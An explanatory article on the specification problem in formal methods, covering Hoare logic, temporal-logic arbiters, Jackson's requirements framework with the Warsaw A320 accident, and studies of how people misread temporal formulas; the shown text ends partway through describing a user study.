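# The Specification Problem in Formal Methods

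## What does a proof of correctness establish?

Formal methods are mathematical techniques for describing what a computer system should do and proving that it does so. Engineers use them for processors, operating-system kernels, cryptographic libraries and other systems where even a rare mistake can be serious. A proof covers every possible input, whereas a test checks only one. But a proof shows only that the system matches a description somebody wrote, and the specification problem is the difficulty of writing that description well.

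A proof of correctness establishes that a model of a system meets a specification. The model is a mathematical description of the system and its surroundings in which, for example, a variable holds a whole number and an instruction turns one state into the next. The theorem is always about this model because mathematics cannot be applied directly to the physical computer, with its voltages and ageing memory chips. The specification states precisely how the system must behave at its boundary with the world. Each step in the proof follows by a rule of logic, starting from axioms about the model. The system is also meant to satisfy a requirement, which is a condition that people want to hold in the world once the system is in use, but the requirement need not appear in the proof.

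Engineers distinguish verification from validation. Verification means checking that a system or model meets its specification. Validation means checking that the specification expresses what people wanted and that the assumptions around it are true. Barry Boehm, a software engineer, gave the distinction its best-known wording: are we building the product right, and are we building the right product? A proof of correctness is verification. Mathematics can also help with validation, but it cannot complete it, because that requires comparing the specification with an intention in somebody's head.

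### A sorting program that does not sort

C. A. R. Hoare's *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969) introduced the notation people still use to state claims about programs. Textbooks now write a Hoare triple as {P} C {Q}, where P is the precondition, C the program and Q the postcondition. (Hoare put the braces around the program.) The triple means that if P holds when C starts, Q holds when C finishes. The precondition "true" allows any input.

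Hoare gave an axiom or rule for each construct of a small programming language. His axiom for assignment works backwards from the result. A condition holds of a variable after the program sets it to some value only if the same condition held of that value beforehand.

Now take a program that receives a list xs and leaves its answer in ys. An obvious postcondition for sorting is that ys is in order, meaning that no element is larger than one that comes after it. Here is a one-line program with its triple:

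```
{true}  ys := empty list  {ys is in order}
```

The proof uses the assignment axiom to substitute the empty list for ys in the postcondition, which gives "the empty list is in order". This is true because an empty list has no two elements that could be out of order. The program is therefore provably correct, even though it discards the user's data.

Teachers like to illustrate incomplete specifications with a sorting specification that requires the output to be in order but does not require it to contain the same elements as the input. *Specifications in Practice*, a course page, gives the example of a program that returns the empty list. The University of Maryland's *Dafny Basics* describes an exam that asked for a program that "takes a list and returns a sorted list"; one student's program returned 1, 2, 3 whatever the input, and the graders felt obliged to give full credit. Andrew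 Appel has students write a "sort" that fills an array with zeros, then prove in a language with a built-in verifier that it meets the postcondition. A slide from the University of Washington's *Another classic mis-specification* shows a program that writes 1 into the first cell, 2 into the second, and so on.

To repair the specification, the Maryland notes first add the requirement that the output contain items from the input, then show that this is too weak. Given 1, 4, 5, 4, a program could return 1, 4, 5, 5, which is in order and uses only numbers from the input but has lost a 4 and gained a 5. The output must instead be a permutation of the input, with the same elements, each appearing the same number of times. Software Foundations' *Insertion Sort*, a textbook chapter, defines a sorting algorithm as a function whose output, for every list, is both in order and a permutation of that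 list. With the permutation condition added, the assignment axiom applied to the one-line program yields "the empty list is a permutation of xs", which holds only if xs was empty to begin with, so the proof from "true" fails, as it should.

Even the repaired condition has a trap in it when the program can change its own input. A program that empties xs and then empties ys ends with ys in order and a permutation of xs. The usual cure is to give the original list a name that the program cannot touch:

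```
{xs = original}  C  {ys is in order, and ys is a permutation of original}
```

People make mistakes with specifications even while explaining them. *Specifications in Practice* gives the correct formula, but its English explanation wrongly states that a program returning the empty list would meet the permutation condition alone. Such a program meets that condition only when the input is also empty. The correct example is a program that returns its input unchanged.

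For a list of plain numbers, the repaired specification allows only one output, because there is only one way to put the numbers in order. But if two customer records share a surname, a sort by surname may put either one first. Anyone who wants ties to keep their original order (a "stable" sort) has to add that requirement, according to the Washington slide. The formula also doesn't cover running time or memory, so an extremely slow sort would still satisfy it. The Software Foundations chapter discusses time and memory use but proves nothing about them.

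Hoare's own worked example has a gap of another kind. The program divides x by y through repeated subtraction. It starts with remainder r = x and quotient q = 0, and as long as y ≤ r, it subtracts y from r and adds 1 to q. The proof uses an invariant, a condition that every pass through the loop preserves, in this case x = r + y × q. The invariant holds at the start because x = x + y × 0, and each pass preserves it because (r − y) + y × (1 + q) equals r + y × q. The loop stops only when r is smaller than y. So when the loop stops, x = r + y × q and the remainder is smaller than the divisor, as division requires. Hoare proves this for all non-negative whole numbers, with no precondition.

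The triple also holds when y = 0, even though the program then subtracts zero forever and never returns, because a triple describes only what is true if the program finishes. Hoare acknowledged this. He called the property necessary but not sufficient for correctness, and he attached to every triple the proviso that the program terminates. Without termination, a program that loops forever on every input satisfies every postcondition, including the one for sorting. (By Hoare's rule for loops, the loop condition is false on exit. If the condition is "true", exit implies a contradiction, from which anything follows.) A proof of total correctness also establishes that the program terminates.

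### Systems that are not supposed to finish

Many systems have no final state for a postcondition to describe. A communication protocol or an engine controller keeps responding to its environment for as long as it runs, and computer scientists call such systems reactive. To specify one, they describe its traces. A trace is an infinite sequence of steps, each recording which signals are on at that moment. Linear temporal logic, which Amir Pnueli proposed for checking programs in 1977, adds operators about time to ordinary logic:

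- G p ("always"): p holds now and at every later step.
- F p ("eventually"): p holds now or at some later step.
- X p ("next"): p holds at the step right after this one.

Finkbeiner and Klein (2018), in *Reactive Synthesis*, illustrate the logic with an arbiter, a circuit that shares one resource, such as a communication bus, between two clients. Client 1 asks for the bus by raising the signal r1 and waits for the grant g1; client 2 has r2 and g2. Their specification has three parts, which in the letter notation come to this:

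```
G ¬(g1 ∧ g2)      the arbiter never grants both at once
G (r1 → F g1)     after any request by client 1, a grant comes
G (r2 → F g2)     after any request by client 2, a grant comes
```

The F in these formulas sets no deadline. If client 1 makes a request at step 5 and receives its grant at step 7, or at step 7,000,000, the trace satisfies the second formula. No finite log of the arbiter's behaviour can show a violation, because the grant might still come later. *Synthesizing Robust Systems with RATSY* (2012) uses a stricter version, G (r1 → X g1), which requires the grant at the next step, so a grant at step 7 would be too late.

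Broadly, three methods connect a system with such a statement. In model checking, a program searches all the behaviours of a finite model for a trace that breaks the formula, and returns any it finds as a counterexample. In deductive proof, a person or an automatic prover derives the claim from axioms and rules, as Hoare did for division. In synthesis, a tool takes the specification alone and either constructs a system that meets it for every possible input or shows that no such system exists.

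Synthesis removes the programmer's mistakes, but Kress-Gazit and Torfah (2019), in *The Challenges in Specifying and Explaining Synthesized Implementations of Reactive Systems*, stress that the synthesized implementation is correct only relative to the specification the user wrote. They show two arbiters that both satisfy the three formulas above. One responds to requests and favours client 1 when both clients send requests at the same time. The other gives each client a grant in turn, regardless of requests.

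### What a proof takes on trust

A proof of correctness applies to a running system only if many things that nobody has proved are also right. Together, these things are called the trusted base. *A Trustworthy Proof Checker* defines the term more narrowly for software, as all the code that the user must explicitly trust as correct. In that paper's system, the trusted base consists of the specification of what counts as safe and a small C program that checks proofs.

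A larger example is seL4, a microkernel (the small, privileged core of an operating system). The paper *seL4* reports a machine-checked proof that connects an abstract specification with the kernel's C code. The proof assumes that the compiler, assembly code, hardware and boot code are correct. According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, users on some processor architectures no longer need to trust the compiler and linker, because an automatic tool formally verifies the output of both. Handwritten assembly, boot code and cache management are still assumed to be correct, and people review them by hand. The project sees no obstacle in principle to proving those parts as well.

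Assumptions about hardware are harder to replace with proofs. The seL4 page lists the assumptions that the hardware works to its specification, has not been tampered with, and runs within its operating conditions. A proof about a chip's design would help establish that the circuit's logic is correct, but would do little to prevent overheating. In 1969, Hoare wrote that proofs of the program, the compiler and the hardware together would give "a confidence limited only by the reliability of the electronics".

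Even proofs about arithmetic rely on assumptions about the machine. Hoare describes a toy machine that can represent only 0, 1, 2 and 3. Adding 1 to 3 on it may stop the program, give 3, or give 0, depending on how its designers chose to handle overflow. All three designs satisfy his nine basic axioms for whole numbers. A proof that also uses an axiom about overflow holds only for machines that satisfy that axiom.

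### Where a sound proof can still fail its users

Even if every step of the proof is valid and the proof checker has no bugs, things can still go wrong in three places.

The specification may not capture what people wanted. For example, a sort that always returns the empty list satisfies a specification that requires only that the output be in order, and a more rigorous proof would not expose the problem. *Insertion Sort* quotes Alan Perlis on the reason: "One can't proceed from the informal to the formal by formal means." The chapter recommends stating the specification in two different ways and proving them equivalent. This catches mistakes in formulation, but it would not have caught this problem, because the empty list satisfies both of the chapter's equivalent definitions of "in order".

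The University of Maryland notes claim that a verified program needs no further testing, but running the student's program from the exam story on the same page on the list 5, 4 immediately shows the fault. In *Retrospective*, Hoare (2009) called it his basic mistake to have treated proof and testing as opposed, when each supports the other, and conceded that verification "cannot protect against errors in the specification itself". The later Hoare seems plainly right on this point, because someone who knows what the program was for can look at a test result and object to it.

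The requirements may also be impossible to meet together. The stricter arbiter must answer each request with a grant at the next step and must never grant both clients at once. If both clients make a request at the same step, the arbiter must give two grants at the next one but is allowed to give only one. Kress-Gazit and Torfah observe that synthesis tools detect this kind of error because they have no system to return, whereas a specification with something missing produces a system and no warning. Users are at risk when somebody then drops a requirement or adds an assumption to make the proof succeed. *Synthesizing Robust Systems with RATSY* assumes that the two clients never make requests at the same time. With that assumption a correct arbiter exists, but whoever builds the clients must prevent simultaneous requests.

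Finally, the model may not match the world. Suppose a fault makes both clients raise their signals together, which the specification assumes never happens. The specification constrains the arbiter only while this assumption holds, so from that moment any behaviour counts as correct. The arbiter in the RATSY example then keeps both grant signals off permanently, whatever the clients do. A single fault has made the bus unavailable, and the theorem about the arbiter is still true. The tool's newer algorithm builds an arbiter that discards one of the two colliding requests and returns to normal service once the clients stop raising their signals together, but its designers first had to consider that their assumption might fail.

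## How do requirements, specifications and assumptions fit together?

The proof about the arbiter assumes that its two clients never make requests at the same time. This is a statement about the clients, and the arbiter cannot make it true. In the 1990s the software researchers Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave developed a framework that separates such assumptions from statements about what the system must do. Zave summarizes it by saying that, for requirements, the environment "is not the most important thing--it is the only thing". She recalls that basic questions about requirements had puzzled them both, and that they felt unable to write meaningful specifications until they had answers. They published the framework in *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering* (1997).

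### The machine and its environment

Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, explains the framework with the example of a lift. He calls the thing to be built the machine, meaning a computer and the software that makes it do a particular job. The environment is the part of the world the machine interacts with, where people will judge its effects. For a lift controller, the environment includes the shaft, the motor, the doors, the buttons and the passengers. For an aircraft's electronics, it includes the pilot, the landing gear and the runway.

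The machine and the environment affect each other only through shared phenomena, which are events and states that belong to both. When the controller switches on the lift motor, the switching is an event in both the computer and the motor switch. When a floor sensor is on, so is a bit in the computer's memory. The machine controls the motor switch, while the environment controls the sensor. Much of what happens in the environment is not shared. For example, the controller cannot detect that a waiting passenger has given up and taken the stairs.

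Requirements usually concern things the machine cannot touch or sense directly. The customer wants the lift car to come to the floor where somebody pressed the button, but the car's position and speed are not shared phenomena. The controller can influence them only because lifts behave in predictable ways. Jackson lists some:

- If the motor is on and set to "up", the car starts to rise within 0.2 seconds.
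- The car can move only vertically, from one floor to the next.
- The sensor at a floor is on whenever the car is between 8.25 inches below the floor and 0.25 inches above it.
- If the motor switches off while the car is rising, the car stops after another 8 inches.

The controller sets the motor to "up", switches it on, waits for the sensor at the right floor, and switches the motor off. The car is then 8.25 inches below the floor. It rises another 8 inches and stops a quarter of an inch short, which is close enough to step out. None of these numbers describes the software. If a worn brake let the car coast 14 inches instead of 8, the same software would leave it almost 6 inches too high.

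### What is true and what people want

Jackson borrows two terms from grammar. An indicative statement claims that something is true, such as that the lift car coasts for 8 inches. An optative statement expresses a wish, such as that the lift should come when somebody presses the button. Both describe the environment once the machine is running, but the environment guarantees the first, while the machine has to bring about the second. Because a new system can change its surroundings, an assumption that was true when the engineers studied the site may be false a year after installation. Jackson mentions traffic patterns and human habits, which are hard to predict.

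The framework has three descriptions. The requirement R is a wish about the environment. The domain assumptions W are claims about how the environment behaves whatever the machine does. The specification S is a wish about shared phenomena only. (Jackson's own letter for the domain assumptions is E.) The central condition is:

```
W, S ⊢ R
```

The symbol ⊢ means that R follows logically from W and S. If the environment behaves as W describes and the machine behaves as S describes, people get what R describes. Jackson insists that R must follow without any further knowledge of the environment, so any fact about brakes or passengers that the argument needs must appear in W, where somebody can question it. Such an argument is called a satisfaction argument, and van Lamsweerde's *From Worlds to Machines* discusses it alongside the questioning of requirements and assumptions.

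A programmer must be able to implement S without knowing anything about lifts. Jackson asks that S reduce to rules of two forms: "whenever c is true, cause e within time t" and "whenever c is true, do not permit e". The condition c may depend only on the history of shared phenomena, and the machine must control e.

A machine can meet S while R fails, because R is about things that S does not mention. The course slides *A reference model for requirements engineering* (Godfrey, Berry and Trefler, 2023) give the example of traffic lights. S requires that the lights never show green in two perpendicular directions at once, and R is that perpendicular traffic does not collide. For S to ensure R, W must include the assumptions that drivers obey the lights and that their cars work. A driver who runs a red light can cause a collision even though the lights meet S.

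The same machine can also succeed in one place and fail in another. *What are requirements?* (Easterbrook, 2004) describes a door that unlocks when somebody enters a valid password. The requirement is that only authorized people get in, and the domain assumption is that they remember their passwords and keep them secret. The assumption may hold in an office. In a care home where residents forget and share their passwords, the software still meets its specification but no longer satisfies the requirement.

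Sometimes no specification can satisfy a requirement. Suppose a customer wants the lift to cancel a request if the passenger who made it gets out early. Jackson points out that this is easy to write as a formula, but with ordinary lift equipment the machine cannot detect which passenger pressed which button. The customer would have to change the environment, for instance by adding equipment that identifies passengers.

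Godfrey and colleagues give three options for engineers who cannot prove W, S ⊢ R: strengthen the specification, strengthen the domain assumptions, or weaken the requirement. Strengthening the assumptions is the easiest on paper and, I think, the easiest to abuse, because an assumption added to W may still be false.

In their level-crossing example, the gate must be down whenever a train is in the crossing, and the specification is to start lowering it when an approaching train is 200 metres away. The proof works once W includes the assumptions that the gate takes 10 seconds to come down and that trains travel below 72 km/h, so they cover less than 200 metres in that time. Somebody still has to find out how fast trains go on that line. The requirement also doesn't cover a car already on the tracks when the gate comes down.

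### Designations

A formula that contains the term "moving on runway" cannot be true or false of a real aircraft until somebody explains what counts as moving on the runway. Jackson does this with designations, each of which pairs a formal term with an informal rule for recognizing what the term stands for. For example, he designates Mother(x, y) as "x is the genetic mother of y". The rule "x is the mother of y" would leave readers unsure whether to include stepmothers and adoptive mothers. No such rule is perfect, and Jackson asks only that it be good enough for the world where the system will operate.

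Some everyday words are too ambiguous to serve as basic terms. In an airline system, for example, it is unclear whether a cancelled flight counts as a "flight", or whether two planes can fly the same busy shuttle flight at once. Jackson instead designates planes, take-offs and landings, which people can recognize reliably. He then defines a trip as a take-off together with the next landing of the same plane. A definition is only shorthand, so it makes no new claim about the world.

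Confusing a definition with a claim can hide an assumption. In Jackson's warehouse example, the expected stock is by definition the sum of all recorded movements in and out. The actual stock is the number of items on the shelves, which somebody can count. Anyone who claims that the two are equal assumes, among other things, that nobody steals anything. That assumption belongs in W, but if the specification uses the word "stock" for both quantities, the assumption is never stated and readers can't question it.

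Jackson also applies this to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a control panel indicated that a valve was shut when it was open. The indicator was supposed to show the valve's position, but it actually showed whether current was flowing in the electromagnet that moved the valve. Jackson blames the lack of an explicit designation for "valve shut". One could equally blame the false domain assumption that the valve always responds to the current.

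### Reverse thrust, worked in full

After landing, a jet can slow down by directing engine thrust forwards. Doing this in the air is dangerous, so the aircraft's computer blocks reverse thrust until the aircraft is on the ground. Godfrey and colleagues present a simplified version of this problem, which they credit to Jackson. It needs four terms, with designations along these lines:

```
moving_on_runway   the aircraft is on the runway and moving along it
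wheels_turning     the wheels of the landing gear are rotating
wheel_pulses       the computer is receiving pulses from the wheel sensors
can_reverse        the computer allows reverse thrust
```

The computer shares only the last two with the environment. It receives the pulses and controls the permission. The descriptions are as follows, where ⇔ means "if and only if":

```
R     can_reverse ⇔ moving_on_runway
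W1    moving_on_runway ⇔ wheels_turning
W2    wheel_pulses ⇔ wheels_turning
S     can_reverse ⇔ wheel_pulses
```

To derive S, the engineer starts from R, which includes the condition "moving on runway". The computer cannot sense this, but W1 lets the engineer replace it with "wheels turning", and W2 lets the engineer replace that with "wheel pulses". The result refers only to shared phenomena, so a programmer can implement it. The proof of W, S ⊢ R uses the same steps in reverse. The computer allows reverse thrust exactly when it receives pulses, it receives pulses exactly when the wheels turn, and the wheels turn exactly when the aircraft is moving on the runway.

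On a wet runway, however, tyres can ride up on a layer of water and slide without turning. This is aquaplaning, and it makes W1 false:

| Situation | Moving on runway | Wheels turning | Pulses | Reverse thrust allowed | S | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal landing | yes | yes | yes | yes | met | met |
| In flight, wheels still | no | no | no | no | met | met |
| Landing, aquaplaning | yes | no | no | no | met | fails |
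| Just after take-off, wheels still spinning | no | yes | yes | yes | met | fails |

In the third row, the pilot needs reverse thrust but cannot get it, even though the sensors and the computer are working perfectly. Testing the software against S would never reveal this problem. In the last row, which the slides do not discuss, W1 fails in the opposite direction, and the computer allows reverse thrust in the air. The error is in the premise W1. Godfrey and colleagues place it in the step from requirement to specification, but the logic of that step is sound.

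### The accident at Warsaw

The example resembles a real accident. On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain, ran off the end of the runway and hit an embankment. One of the six crew and one of the 64 passengers died. According to the Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994), the reversers did not depend on wheel rotation, as they do in the classroom version. They could deploy only when the shock absorbers on both main landing legs were compressed, which took a load of at least 6,300 kg on each. The ground spoilers, panels on the wings that reduce lift after landing, could deploy when either both shock absorbers were compressed or the wheels on both main legs were turning faster than the equivalent of 72 knots.

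The crew had heard warnings of windshear, a sudden change in the wind, and had increased their approach speed. They also had a tailwind well above the aircraft's 10-knot limit. They banked to the right against the crosswind, and the right leg touched down 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway. Four seconds later the reverser levers were at full, but nothing happened. The spoilers and reversers began to work only when the left leg registered contact, nine seconds after the right one and 1,525 metres along the runway. The aircraft was still doing 72 knots when it reached the end of the runway.

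In *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence*, Leyman (1996) estimates the load on the wheels to explain why the shock absorbers took so long to compress. He calculates that at 149 knots the wings were still carrying 49.5 tonnes, which left only 9.3 tonnes on the wheels. Compressing both main shock absorbers takes 12.6 tonnes. Even with the wings level, the braking sequence would have started about four seconds late.

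The false assumption at Warsaw was therefore that an aircraft on the runway has enough weight on both main legs to compress them. Like W1, it links what matters to what the computer can sense. Aquaplaning did not make the assumption false, but it did make the braking worse. The commission thought aquaplaning had probably affected the aircraft from the start of the rollout, helped by worn tyres and several millimetres of water.

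Leyman gives aquaplaning a larger role, arguing that it stopped the wheels from spinning up and so prevented a second trigger from working for both the spoilers and the reversers. But the official description of the braking system includes no such trigger for the reversers, and it is safer to follow because Leyman takes his sequence of events from the official report. The logical form of Jackson's version fits the accident, but his version is not a reliable account of how the A320 worked.

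The braking logic was not the only thing that went wrong. Leyman calculates that the aircraft needed 3,160 metres to stop, and that it would have stopped in 2,745 if contact by one main leg and the nose leg had been enough to start the braking sequence. Keeping to the airline's limits on speed and tailwind would have reduced the distance to 2,225 metres. The Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw named the crew's decisions as the cause, and added that the design of the braking systems and gaps in the operations manual had affected their actions. It recommended that the manufacturer consider letting crews override the lockout in an emergency. An override would remove the dependence on shock absorbers, but the safety argument would then rely on the assumption that pilots never use it in the air by mistake.

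### The reference model of 2000

Carl Gunter, Elsa Gunter, Jackson and Zave condensed the framework in *A Reference Model for Requirements and Specifications* (2000). Their model has separate terms for the program, P, and for the computer that runs it, M. This splits the argument into two parts:

```
M, P ⊢ S     the program, running on this computer, meets the specification
W, S ⊢ R     under the domain assumptions, the specification secures the requirement
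```

Together these give W, M, P ⊢ R, in which S no longer appears. S lets programmers prove the first line without knowing anything about runways, and lets requirements engineers prove the second without reading any code. The seL4 proof is a proof of the first kind, and its assumption that the hardware works correctly is part of M.

The model also requires W, S and R to be jointly consistent, meaning that at least one possible course of events makes all of them true. Otherwise, a contradiction could make the proof succeed. Suppose W includes that the aircraft sometimes flies and that its wheels don't turn in flight, and an author mistakenly writes in S that wheel pulses arrive at all times. These statements and W2 contradict each other, so W, S ⊢ R would hold for any R, including the opposite of the intended one. The mistake is easier to spot if the author has noted what the environment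 controls and what the program controls, because the environment controls the pulses and no program can guarantee them.

*The engineering roles of requirements and specification*, a later paper, objects that the reference model separates the world from the machine but does not explain how to use the separation to help assure that a system is valid. The objection is fair for W and R, because the model identifies what people have to check in them, but people cannot check it by proof.

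### What a proof can and cannot settle

Easterbrook divides verification into two questions, which match the two lines of the reference model. The first asks whether the program on its computer satisfies the specification (S), and the second asks whether the specification satisfies the requirements (R), given the domain assumptions (W). He considers the first entirely objective if the specification is precise enough and the properties of the program and computer are known, and he thinks a tool could conceivably answer it. The second is also a matter of logic once somebody has written W, S and R as formulas.

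Validation also involves two questions: have the engineers found and understood all the relevant requirements, and all the relevant domain properties? Neither has a mathematical answer. Somebody has to measure whether a lift coasts for 8 inches, and the measurement may be out of date once the brake wears. If W turns out to be false, the entailment is still valid, but it may no longer be useful.

It is harder still to tell whether R is what people want, partly because people change their minds. Easterbrook notes that a user who sees an early prototype will usually think of new things she wants the system to do. People also overlook things when writing R. Godfrey and colleagues mention a flock of geese near a jet engine, which may greatly affect an aircraft's behaviour.

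Designations give the rules for recognizing in the world the things that formal terms refer to, and these rules are never perfect. Jackson therefore concludes that the claim that a system satisfies its requirements cannot be more accurate than the match between the formal terms and the world, however careful the reasoning.

Engineers can still reduce how much they assume. Godfrey and colleagues advise asking, for each domain assumption, how likely it is to fail, how serious a failure would be, and whether the system should detect it and react. Where power cuts are common, for example, the specification for a traffic light can require a backup battery that keeps the light flashing red in every direction. They also imagine steel walls that pop up when the light turns red, so that nobody has to assume drivers will stop, but W would then have to include the assumption that the walls come up.

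## What is lost when a sentence becomes a formula?

Requirements usually start as sentences, and someone has to translate each one into a formula before anyone can prove anything about it. A sentence can leave open questions that a formula has to settle, so the translator makes decisions that the writer may never have thought about. A reader who sees only the formula cannot tell which parts came from the original sentence.

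*FRET Tutorial* (Pressburger, 2022) describes ten challenge problems that Lockheed Martin Aeronautics created to test formal-methods tools. One is a simplified autopilot, with requirements in plain English, that commands a safety manoeuvre when there is a hazard. *Capture, Analyze, Diagnose*, a set of NASA slides by Katis, Mavridou and colleagues, uses a version of one of these requirements, labelled FSM-007. When "the system is supported and sensor data is good", the autopilot must change from MANEUVER to TRANSITION within five ticks, or steps of the trace.

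### Translating FSM-007

The engineer first chooses a vocabulary. Katis and colleagues give the autopilot three inputs, each true or false: standby (the pilot is in control), supported, and good (describing the sensor data). The output, STATE, can be MANEUVER, STANDBY or TRANSITION. These names still need designations. For instance, if one of three sensors disagrees with the other two, somebody who knows the aircraft must decide whether the data count as good.

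A requirement's scope is the part of the run during which it applies. An autopilot can change "from MANEUVER" only if it is in MANEUVER, so it is natural to apply the requirement only then.

The trigger is harder, because "when" can mean "at every tick where this is true" or "at the tick where this becomes true". Suppose the autopilot enters MANEUVER after the system has been supported, with good data, for an hour. On the first reading, the autopilot has five ticks to leave. On the second, it may stay in MANEUVER indefinitely, because the condition became true an hour earlier.

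The engineer has to decide whether the five ticks include the tick of the trigger. It is also unclear whether the autopilot must go straight from MANEUVER to TRANSITION or may pass through STANDBY first.

FSM-007 has no exceptions, but an engineer may well want one. The sensor data could turn bad two ticks after the trigger, before the autopilot has changed state, and the requirement doesn't specify whether the autopilot must still do so.

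Here are three defensible formulas. In them, c stands for "supported and good", and F≤5 p means that p holds at one or more of the next five ticks. The operator U stands for "until", so p U q means that q holds now or at a later tick and p holds at every tick before that.

```
Persisting   G ((MANEUVER ∧ c) → F≤5 TRANSITION)
Lapsing      G ((MANEUVER ∧ c) → F≤5 (TRANSITION ∨ ¬c))
Direct       G ((MANEUVER ∧ c) → (F≤5 TRANSITION ∧ (MANEUVER U TRANSITION)))
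```

Under the persisting formula, the duty to change remains even if c stops being true. Under the lapsing formula, the duty ends as soon as c is false. A short trace separates them:

| Tick | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 onwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| supported | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| good | yes | yes | no | no | no | no | no |
| STATE | MANEUVER | MANEUVER | MANEUVER | MANEUVER | MANEUVER | MANEUVER | MANEUVER |

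This trace violates the persisting formula, because c was true at tick 0 and the autopilot had not reached TRANSITION by tick 5. It satisfies the lapsing formula, because the data turned bad at tick 2.

Both formulas have consequences that whoever wrote the sentence might dislike. The persisting formula can force the autopilot to leave a safety manoeuvre while its sensor data are bad. The lapsing formula lets it stay in MANEUVER forever if the data are good for five ticks, bad for one, good for five again, and so on. An autopilot that always changes at the next tick satisfies both formulas, so testing it would never reveal which one the engineers had chosen.

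The direct formula also rules out passing through another state on the way to TRANSITION. If the pilot takes over at tick 2, which puts the autopilot in STANDBY, and the autopilot reaches TRANSITION at tick 4, the run satisfies the persisting formula but not the direct one. None of the three formulas prohibits the autopilot from entering TRANSITION when the data are bad, so someone who took "when" to mean "only when" would need another formula.

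### What structured English settles

One way to reduce these choices is to restrict the English. Giannakopoulou, Pressburger and colleagues, in *Formal Requirements Elicitation with FRET*, present a NASA tool whose users write requirements in a limited language called FRETish. Each sentence has fixed slots for the scope, the condition, the component that must act, the timing and the response. FRET turns the sentence into temporal logic, explains its exact meaning in words and diagrams, and lets users simulate the formula to see whether it matches what they intended. A FRETish version of FSM-007 could be:

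```
when STATE = MANEUVER & supported & good
autopilot shall within 5 ticks satisfy STATE = TRANSITION
```

As Pressburger explains, a FRETish condition triggers when it becomes true. For this sentence, checking the condition at every tick would give the same result, provided that a condition true from the start also counts as a trigger. The condition can hold only in MANEUVER, so if the autopilot reaches TRANSITION within five ticks of the trigger, it also meets the five-tick deadline counted from any later tick at which the condition still held.

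The duty persists because nothing in the sentence cancels it. An engineer who wants it to lapse must add that to the response, for example as "STATE = TRANSITION | !supported | !good", where "|" means "or" and "!" means "not".

Everyone who knows FRETish will read the sentence the same way, but that reading may not be what the aircraft's engineers meant. According to NASA slides, another sentence from the same autopilot problem had three interpretations, and the model of the autopilot satisfied none of them. Lorch, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Methods in Requirements Engineering*, surveyed 59 tools for analysing requirements and call correctness, in the sense of capturing the intended meaning, a "slippery notion". In their example, a requirement that a counter at the door of a room show how many people have entered is clear, but it is wrong if the customer wants to know how many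 are inside. Mendoza, Mavridou and colleagues use language models to draft the structured sentence, but somebody still has to check that it has the right meaning.

Property patterns are an older aid, and FRETish borrows from them. As Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, mention, Dwyer and colleagues built a taxonomy of recurring kinds of specification from industrial and academic examples. An engineer picks a pattern, such as "p never happens" or "s responds to p", together with a scope, such as the whole run or the time before some event r, and copies the matching formula. For "s responds to p" the formulas are:

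```
whole run    G (p → F s)
before r     F r → ((p → (¬r U (s ∧ ¬r))) U r)
```

The formula for "before r" requires that, if r ever happens, an s follows each earlier p before r happens. Limiting the scope adds only two words to the English but makes the formula much harder to write from scratch, so a catalogue saves work and prevents mistakes. But the engineer can still choose the wrong pattern. The response pattern, for example, sets no deadline, so it cannot express the five-tick deadline in FSM-007.

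### How well people read and write formulas

An engineer who uses FRET or a catalogue of patterns can check the resulting formula by reading it, if people can read such formulas reliably. Greenman and colleagues began to doubt that they can after a research talk in which a roboticist introducing linear temporal logic made a mistake that neither he nor the rest of the audience noticed.

They ran four rounds of surveys over two years. In the first round, 90 students wrote questions for one another and answered them, which gave the researchers a list of likely misunderstandings. The researchers then put refined versions of the questions to 57 more students, 29 researchers who had used the logic before, and 11 students who explained their reasoning aloud. Most questions were about a panel with a red, a green and a blue light. The table gives the share of wrong answers.

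| Task | 57 students | 29 researchers | 11 students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a formula for an English sentence | 47% | 28% | 47% |
| Explain a formula in English | 23% | 15% | 24% |

The most common mistake in writing formulas was to leave out the G ("always") operator. Without its G, the persisting formula for FSM-007 would apply only to tick 0, so an autopilot that started in STANDBY would satisfy it whatever it did afterwards.

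Another question called for a formula meaning that the red light is on in exactly one state. One wrong answer was F (Red ∧ X G ¬Red), which means that at some point the light is on and from the next step it stays off. A light that comes on at steps 2, 5 and 9 before going off for good also satisfies this formula, because the condition in parentheses is true at step 9. Four of the researchers' wrong formulas used F in this way, as if it picked out the first suitable moment.

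People also misread "until". Half of the 57 students and nine of the 11 thought that "x until y" could be true even if y never happened. *Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026) illustrates a different confusion, about whether x has to stop when y starts. In the logic x does not have to stop, but in everyday English "I'll wait until noon" suggests that the waiting ends at noon.

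The choice of keywords can make this worse. Some students used a language whose keyword for X was "after", and they wrote it between two conditions, as in English. The tool accepted this because it treated the space before "after" as an "and". When Greenman and colleagues reported the problem, the board responsible for Alloy, the language the tool was based on, agreed to change the rule.

Some of the unexpected answers arose because the English was ambiguous. When students formalized a statement that the blue light will turn on, some required the light to be off at the start and others did not. Greenman and colleagues classified both readings as reasonable. The word "when" in FSM-007 is similarly ambiguous.

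Most participants were students on a single university course, and they had no solver to show them example traces. Engineers with better tools might do better, but Greenman and colleagues point out that a tool will not catch every such mistake, because the system and the formula may be wrong in the same way. Greenman, Prasad and colleagues report later surveys, with over 3,000 responses, in *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*. Two classes that had studied the logic made mistakes in 21% and 25% of the formulas they wrote, compared with 34% for researchers at a specialist symposium and 66% for novices who had only a textbook to learn from. Some of these questions concerned a variant of the logic for traces that end, so the figures are not directly comparable with the earlier ones.

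### Judging whether a specification is good enough

Explaining what a formula means is easier than deciding whether it guarantees what somebody wants. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested the harder task with signal temporal logic, which adds numerical signals and time limits to the operators above. For example, G[470,491] (z < 1.69) means that z stays below 1.69 from time 470 to 491.

Their 62 participants, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods, saw a grid on which a blue team had to capture a flag without running into stationary red players. Each participant judged 30 specifications for the blue team's movements, deciding whether every plan that met the specification would win, some plan that met it could lose, or no plan could meet it. The researchers paid a bonus for each correct answer.

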